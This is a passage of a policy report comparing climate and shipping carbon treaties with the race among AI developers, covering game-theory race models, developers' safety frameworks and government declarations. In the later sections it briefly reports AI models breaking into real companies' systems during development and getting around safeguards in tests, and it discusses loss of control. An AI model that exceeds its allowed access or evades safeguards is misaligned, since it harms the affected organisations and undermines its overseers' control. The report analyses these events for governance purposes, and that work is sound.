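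But the deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves. If Turkey charges its steelmakers €50 a tonne, it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and Britain plans to introduce a border charge in January 2027. These steps fit the theory that a trade measure can spread a policy, though the EU's charge isn't the only cause, since China already had plans to widen its market years earlier.

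Other governments have opposed the charge. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and India's trade minister threatened retaliation. In August 2025, the EU promised the United States to look for more flexibility in how it applies the rules. The EU has a stronger legal defence than Nordhaus's club would have, because European producers pay for carbon too, and trade law makes exceptions for some environmental measures. Even a clear ruling might not settle the dispute, since the WTO's appeals court stopped working in December 2019 and a government that loses can block the decision by appealing.

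India also argues that rich countries caused most of the warming and shouldn't make poorer ones pay the same carbon price. The EU can reply that its own factories pay that price, but that doesn't address past emissions. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money in response to a similar complaint, whereas the EU keeps the revenue from its border charge.

### A carbon price for ships

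Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Trade-based enforcement ought to suit it, because ships have to visit ports. Members of the main treaty on pollution from ships also apply its rules to visiting ships from non-member countries, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country that has not joined.

The same treaty contains one of the better examples of enforcement outside ozone protection. Tanker crews used to ignore limits on how much oil they could wash into the sea because inspectors rarely caught them. Governments then required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check in port. In a 1994 study, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all owners complied with the tank rule, even though it was expensive.

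In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for their emissions, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, set two limits on a ship's emissions per unit of fuel energy. Ships would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, part of which would help developing countries clean up their shipping. Like the ozone treaty, the plan combined a penalty with payments.

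The United States threatened to penalize countries that supported the Net-Zero Framework for international shipping. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) lists port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions among the measures Washington was considering. It also quotes the American government's description of the plan as a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations". In October 2025, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone a decision on the framework for a year.

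In this case, a threat to restrict trade helped stop an agreement. Barrett's theory explains how such threats can hold a treaty together, but any country with a large enough market can make them. The United States wanted the ozone treaty but opposed this one. Its threats probably weren't the only reason for the delay, since oil producers had opposed the plan from the start, but support weakened considerably after the threats.

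The IMO's rules also make a few governments unusually important. The IMO can adopt such a measure by a two-thirds majority, but the measure fails if countries with half of the world's shipping tonnage object. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage. All three are small countries with close ties to the United States.

Governments met in London and deferred the decision for a second time on 4 December 2026. Most still backed the plan's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his argument that forcing a vote could make it harder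 to agree on how to carry out the rules. His argument has some merit, because a few large registries could easily block the measure.

The compromise text they will negotiate in April 2027 is weaker. It starts with a single limit and leaves the numbers for later, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let shipping companies invest in clean projects instead of paying into the fund. The companies could own the projects and earn returns, so a company whose ship broke the limit might profit. A delegate close to the talks told Carbon Brief that most of the investment would go to profitable projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

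The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, was disappointed by the delay. Its members want one global rule before they spend billions on ships that run on new fuels, and they want it to replace regional carbon charges such as the EU's. DuPont wanted a global rule for similar reasons in the 1980s, but by then the American government wanted one too.

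## Is the race among AI developers the same kind of problem?

In note 29 of his paper, Bostrom describes a race to build machine superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, the kind in which a few powerful actors can each cause the catastrophe. He therefore treats it differently from his worse version of global warming. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take bigger risks. Bostrom calls such dangers "risk externalities", because a developer that takes risks for its own gain also endangers everyone else.

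This difference from emissions affects what a treaty would have to achieve. If countries that make 90 per cent of the world's CFCs stop making them, and production doesn't move elsewhere, the ozone layer gets most of the benefit. If nine of ten AI developers hold back and the tenth launches a system that nobody can control, the other nine have only delayed the harm. But a single developer that holds back may well change the outcome, which no single driver can do by driving less.

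### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of the race that most later models start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

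A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety level by a small amount, *ε*.

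- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

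Both teams would be better off with complete safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team alone lowered its safety level to 0.8, it would win 68 per cent of the time and its expected payoff would rise to 0.54. Its rival would respond in kind, and both would end up at a safety level of 0.5, with an expected payoff of only 0.25 each. If one team then returned to complete safety alone, it would win one time in eight and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

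Adding teams weakens restraint for much the same reason as adding drivers does. A driver bears only 1/*n* of the damage from a trip, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which has a 1/*n* chance.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give in four cases.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
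|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Lower enmity and a higher *μ* (meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners) help in every case. More teams usually make things worse, except when teams know only their own capabilities and *μ* is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

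These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once, and the result on information depends heavily on that assumption.

### What happens when developers can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises.

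If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*). Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth, and they will keep pace with safety research only if the risk of disaster is at least that high. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses more by slowing down, because it also falls behind the rival, so it will keep racing until the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

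With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1 in the model's units of risk. Below 0.5, restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint can last, so the firms are in something like a coordination game. Above 1, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that waits for the research gives up less growth.

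Fudenberg and Koh conclude that information about rivals can restrain a race, contrary to the 2013 model. A firm is less likely to speed up if it knows its rivals would see this and speed up too. But if firms keep new AI models secret for months before release, a cheat can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. In the 2013 model, teams could not react to each other, so information could only tempt them to take risks. The newer result is the better guide because real developers constantly revise their plans, although news that a rival is close behind could still cause a panic.

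Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look at two states instead of two firms. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The cost of a catastrophe, *C*, is relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a *C* of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

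| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

When one state is well ahead, there is a fourth possibility, called "subversion". The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence consistent with the laggard's behaviour.

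Only relative payoffs matter in these models, so raising *C* has the same effect as lowering enmity. Allowing a very high *C* is therefore less of a departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Their coordination game seems to come mainly from giving states two options instead of a range of safety levels. The "pause" in their model is also an odd sort of moratorium, because one of the two states still wins the race with a safe superintelligence. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether states would race carefully than whether they would stop.

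### How the race differs from emissions

| | Greenhouse gas emissions | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Billions of people and nearly 200 governments | A few leading developers and, mainly, two states |
| How the harm arises | It adds up, tonne by tonne | One failure could be enough |
| Gain from being first | Little | Possibly enormous |
| Who suffers | Mostly other people, often decades later | The developer along with everyone else |
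| Reversibility | Slow and partial | None after extinction or a permanent loss of control |
| Visible damage | Measurable and growing | Possibly very little before the disaster |
| Repeated play | Yearly decisions for decades | Many rounds, but one of them may end the game |

Two of these differences should make the AI race easier to stop. A few developers can reach an agreement more easily than nearly 200 governments can. A developer that destroys the world also destroys itself, whereas a coal company's owners can profit all their lives and leave the worst damage to later generations.

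A developer may still take far more risk than the public would accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A company may decide that the potential gains justify a 5 per cent risk to its own future, but it would also be risking the lives of billions of people who would share little of those gains.

The other differences mostly make the race harder to stop. The personal blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that problems such as overfishing get easier to solve as the damage mounts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.) Once the fish are gone, nobody gains from overfishing, everyone can see the damage, and the fishing fleets have to deal with one another every year. A lead in AI, by contrast, may grow with use, and outsiders can't easily see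 how careful a developer is. The post is too optimistic about climate change, where thirty years of visible warming have not produced a treaty that makes countries cut emissions deeply. But it is probably right that AI developers can't count on a slow, obvious deterioration to make them negotiate.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race with many rounds that ends when one country builds AGI. While AGI is a long way off, countries care mostly about their gains in the meantime, and restraint can last if it benefits them more than racing ahead. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more and restraint becomes harder to sustain, so cooperation weakens when it is most needed. Restraint may be harder even in the early rounds than the report suggests, because companies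 that sell each new AI model probably earn more by moving faster.

The line between harm that adds up and a single fatal failure is also less sharp than the table suggests. Suppose five developers each release 20 powerful systems, and each release has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. No single release looks very dangerous, but the total risk is 39 per cent, because probability adds up here instead of damage. If one developer stopped, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, a much bigger difference than any one driver could make.

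Accumulating risk can also change what kind of game the players are in. In each round of the race experiment, a player earned more by being unsafe, even if the other player was unsafe too. Over the whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each, minus whatever they lost to accumulated risk. Once that risk exceeded about 13 per cent, both would have been better off if both had played safe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise suggests that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

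### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be very unstable because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He noted how badly climate treaties had gone and called climate a "dramatically easier problem". The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him and the commentator Hunter Ash. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but Ash thinks that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. If so, a country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with.

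The single-round version of the RAND model shows what this argument needs. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Let *x* be the chance that a country wins if it holds back while its rival accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 24. If the danger lowers its payoff by less than 24, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If the danger lowers it by more than 24, the race becomes a coordination game.

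*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Every player would suffer it equally, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. In the RAND model, this reasoning works only if the rival is already accelerating, because a country then incurs *c* whatever it does. If the rival is holding back, the country incurs *c* only if it accelerates, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal.

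### The case for a coordination game

Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that this is true only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a disaster is worth −9, and a pause by both sides is worth 0. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

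| Chance that a superintelligence causes disaster | Both pause | Build while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 11% | 0 | −0.1 | −1.88 | −0.99 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, it becomes a stag hunt, because building is no longer worthwhile if the rival pauses. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at 1 per cent. How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, although the fear of losing dominates most talk about the race.

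A stag hunt can still end badly if the two sides don't trust each other enough. At 11 per cent, a government should pause only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. At 20 per cent, it needs to be only about 44 per cent sure. Just above the crossover, each side would therefore need to be almost certain that the other will pause. The post acknowledges that verification is the hard part.

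The payoffs are also disputable. A commenter on the post suggested that a leader might value winning very highly, since a superintelligence could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the table, an official who thought a disaster was only twice as bad as winning is good would want to build alone at any risk of disaster below 33 per cent.

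Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a rival might go to war to stop that state from building it, and the winner might lose control of the system or use it to undermine democracy at home. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer a joint agreement. They call the race a "trust dilemma" for this reason.

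Racing may also increase the chance of disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that competition draws people away from that research. Much of the research tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if the developer is willing to stop if it is. If racing raised the chance of disaster from 8 to 16 per cent, the game in the table would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

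Logic alone cannot settle whether the AI race is a coordination game, because the same model can produce that game or a different one depending on a few values that nobody knows. But the coordination argument is stronger for AI than for climate policy in one respect, because new evidence that advanced AI is hard to control would give each government a selfish reason to hold back. A country that learns that warming is worse than expected still receives only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts. For the evidence to have this effect on AI, each government would have to believe it and know that its rival does too.

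### Is it a race at all?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a weapon. For example, a hospital in one country can benefit from a system built in another.

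The competitors may not have the same goal. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States focuses on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about getting models widely used. They also note that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader. In their formula, this would bring *B* closer to *A*, so a modest risk would be enough to make restraint stable.

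Talk of a race could also help cause one. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. In a coordination game, that belief decides the outcome. Politicians who tell the public that the other side will never stop therefore help make their prediction come true.

Still, the word "race" fits the contest at the frontier fairly well, though it is misleading about most of what companies and governments do with AI. Leading companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to get there first. Scholars who reject "arms race" as a label for AI in general accept that there could be an arms race in military uses of AI.

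### Handing over control a little at a time

The types of vulnerability look different if one counts everyone who uses AI, not only those who build the most advanced systems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI development as a problem with many players by counting laboratories, other technology companies, universities, states and open-source communities together, though it acknowledges that one set of payoffs may not fit them all. Separating these groups is more useful because some harms could come from millions of users even if no developer launched a catastrophic system. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such harms "systemic" and include mass unemployment and growing dependence on machines.

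*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could eventually lose their influence over governments and companies for good, without any sudden leap in technology or any hostile AI. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. As AI systems take over more work and more decisions, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

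This closely matches Type-2b. Suppose a company can save $50,000 a year by replacing a manager with an AI system. The effect on humanity's overall influence is too small to notice, and the company's owners bear only a tiny share of it, so they make the switch. Millions of other companies, along with government departments and armies, face the same choice. They are also under more pressure than the drivers, since a company that refuses to use cheaper methods might go bankrupt.

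One objection is that the harm may never exceed the benefit. Burning coal damages the climate however well the owner runs the power station, but handing a decision to an AI system does no similar damage if the system does what people want and they can take the decision back. The argument therefore depends on control being hard to recover. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more data and research.

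*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long slowdown would give institutions time to adapt. Voters could also respond before it was too late, for example by requiring a human to make certain decisions. This objection is serious because the process would be slow, and a government can regulate its own companies much more easily than it can stop a foreign rival. But a government that regulated strictly might fall behind other countries, and officials who relied on AI for advice and tax revenue might hesitate to restrict it.

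Gradual disempowerment might not count as devastation by Bostrom's usual standard, which requires mass death or a collapse in world GDP, because the economy could boom while people lost control of it. But he also mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis that concerns only extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's potential, and an irreversible loss of control could qualify under that version.

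### The spread of cheap open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose a foreign developer releases one that works well and costs much less to use than the domestic alternatives, and companies start building their products on it.

The companies' incentives resemble the drivers'. Each company saves money, and its choice alone adds almost nothing to the country's dependence on foreign software. Once thousands of companies have built products on the same models, switching becomes expensive for all of them, and a hidden flaw could affect them all at once.

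But this dependence is far less serious than a civilizational catastrophe, and a country could reduce it by developing its own open models. The companies could also reply that they benefit from low prices and the freedom to run a model on their own computers, and that relying on two or three domestic suppliers is risky too.

Open weights raise a more serious concern if a future model could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That danger belongs under Type-1, however, because one user who wanted to cause mass destruction would be enough. The developer that released the weights would also have made the important decision, and there are far fewer such developers than users.

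Cheap open models affect the race in two opposing ways. They allow more teams to compete, which usually raises the risk in the 2013 model. *Why AGI is not like climate change* observes that they also make it harder for a winner to keep its lead. A shorter lead is worth less, so governments have less reason to race for it. This second effect depends on rivals catching up quickly. If the first superintelligence could stop anyone else from building one, open models a few months behind would not threaten the winner's lead.

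## How have AI developers and governments handled the race so far?

So far, the governance of AI resembles climate policy after the Paris Agreement more than it resembles the Montreal Protocol. The leading developers write their own safety rules and can revise them at will, while governments mostly sign declarations that carry no penalties. A few developments resemble the ozone talks of the mid-1980s, when governments had agreed to study the problem but had not yet agreed to any limits.

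Developers set out their rules in safety frameworks, where a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will use. The three considered here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers its AI division, Google DeepMind. Each company explains what it may do if a rival is less careful.

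| | If a rival has weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It keeps its own basic plans but makes no firm promise to take the stricter steps it wants from the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If rivals' riskiness is a major reason for going ahead, it must explain the comparison, and its board and a separate trust must approve |
| OpenAI | It may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | It must confirm the rival's action, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
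| Google | It may count this in favour of a release, because "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | None in the clause itself |

The argument about marginal risk is the same as the driver's argument earlier in this report, and it can be sound. Suppose five developers have models that could help build a weapon, and criminals use whichever is least protected. Once one developer drops its safeguards, the other four can truthfully argue that dropping theirs would add little danger. But if they all do so, all five would have to act to restore the protection.

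OpenAI's conditions offer some defence against this. If every developer adopted them and kept to them, nobody could be the first to weaken its safeguards. But if even one developer without such a rule weakened its safeguards, all the others could lower theirs to just above its level, provided they could tell what that level was.

Google considers rival models when judging whether people could misuse its own, but not in its test for releasing a model that could automate AI research. This distinction makes sense because a weapon recipe does less extra harm if it is already available elsewhere, whereas a second AI system that escapes control is a new danger. Even for models that could automate AI research, though, Google may accept protection against theft that only matches what other developers use.

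### From firm promises to conditional ones

These three companies once made a simpler promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and 13 others agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. They made no exception for cases where rivals were reckless, but each company chose its own thresholds.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and later described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A note in the 2024 edition allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around that exception, arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that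 this had not happened yet.

City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* blamed commercial pressure. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had always expected to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent. That claim has some merit, since the company now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic released four more versions by July and still listed the July version as current in December. One of these clarified that the company might pause even in situations its conditional promises don't cover.

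*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic's revised policy is also some of the clearest evidence that the race models describe something real, because in it a leading developer states that how careful it can be depends on its rivals.

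OpenAI's promises about how it will respond to rivals have also changed. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The clause it added in April 2025 allows it to relax its own safeguards if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. When OpenAI announced the change, it set conditions, including that its safeguards would remain stronger than the rival's.

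Google's revisions are more mixed. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The current edition says, more mildly, that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the April 2026 edition also added earlier warning levels and recommended stronger protection against theft for several kinds of dangerous model.

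Unlike countries under the Paris climate agreement, AI developers have not promised one another that each new version of their commitments will go further than the last.

However, some of their rules now have legal force. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets this law and the European Union's rules (OpenAI, 2026). California lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so its law does more to hold them to their stated commitments than to limit the risks they take. This makes it weaker than the 1978 American ban on CFC sprays, which restricted the product itself.

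### Offers to slow down together

Executives have said they would go slower if others did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar speed. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could probably reach an agreement.

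Those who make such offers don't have to act until somebody meets the condition. The European Community offered a carbon tax on similar terms in the early 1990s and never had to impose it.

Anthropic has put its offer in writing. The offer applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

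- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In that case it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that matters most. The second promise works like a treaty that takes effect only when every country has ratified it, a much stricter condition than the Montreal Protocol's. That strictness is reasonable because one developer's failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But it also lets one careless competitor release Anthropic from the promise, and that competitor faces no penalty.

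The developers' finances also make waiting expensive. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company with such obligations needs to grow quickly. If it paused training, it could still use the computers for safety research or to serve customers with existing models, so not all of the money would be wasted. But customers might leave for a rival with a better model.

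### Shorter tests and temporary pauses

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models for serious risks, whereas some had months to test GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly after these reports. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the difference, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing which tests the company dropped.

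A second dispute concerns OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

There is firmer evidence that OpenAI's models advanced faster than its safety rules. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest danger level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached it. This doesn't prove that competition was to blame, since a company without rivals could also misjudge how fast its models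 would improve.

The same episode provides one of the best examples of restraint. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

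OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the simplest prisoner's dilemma account of the race. But another break-in would have damaged OpenAI itself, and the race models predict more caution when a developer would bear the harm itself.

In September 2026, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That protects people from misuse, but it does less to slow the race. A developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research, and rivals may have to guess how capable the model is.

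Rivals have also cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour in 2025. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing, as Axios reported. On 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms. The companies withheld their methods and told the US government about the findings before announcing them.

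This was responsible but also fairly easy, because neither company could expect to gain much by publishing a method that criminals might use against its customers. Holding back a profitable model would be a much harder test of whether they can cooperate.

### What role-playing games suggest

Some researchers study the AI race by having people act it out, since nobody can rerun the real one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Players play governments and technology companies and decide what to build, what to keep secret and whom to trust as AI improves.

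The facilitators found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players negotiated agreements but often had trouble making them last. Theft of AI technology and sudden crises could also change the course of a game.

These results are weak evidence about real governments. The designers decided how quickly AI could advance and how dangerous it would be, so the games partly reflect their expectations. The findings are also facilitators' observations, not measurements from a controlled experiment. Players lose nothing if their country falls behind, and a minister with months to consult advisers may behave differently from someone with an afternoon to play. The games are more useful for finding problems negotiators might overlook, such as what happens to an agreement after a theft, than for estimating how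 likely cooperation is.

### Declarations without limits

Governments began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. As Barrett would expect, countries quickly joined agreements that required little of them.

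In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their tests (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*).

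Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

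Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it even though their own government had not.

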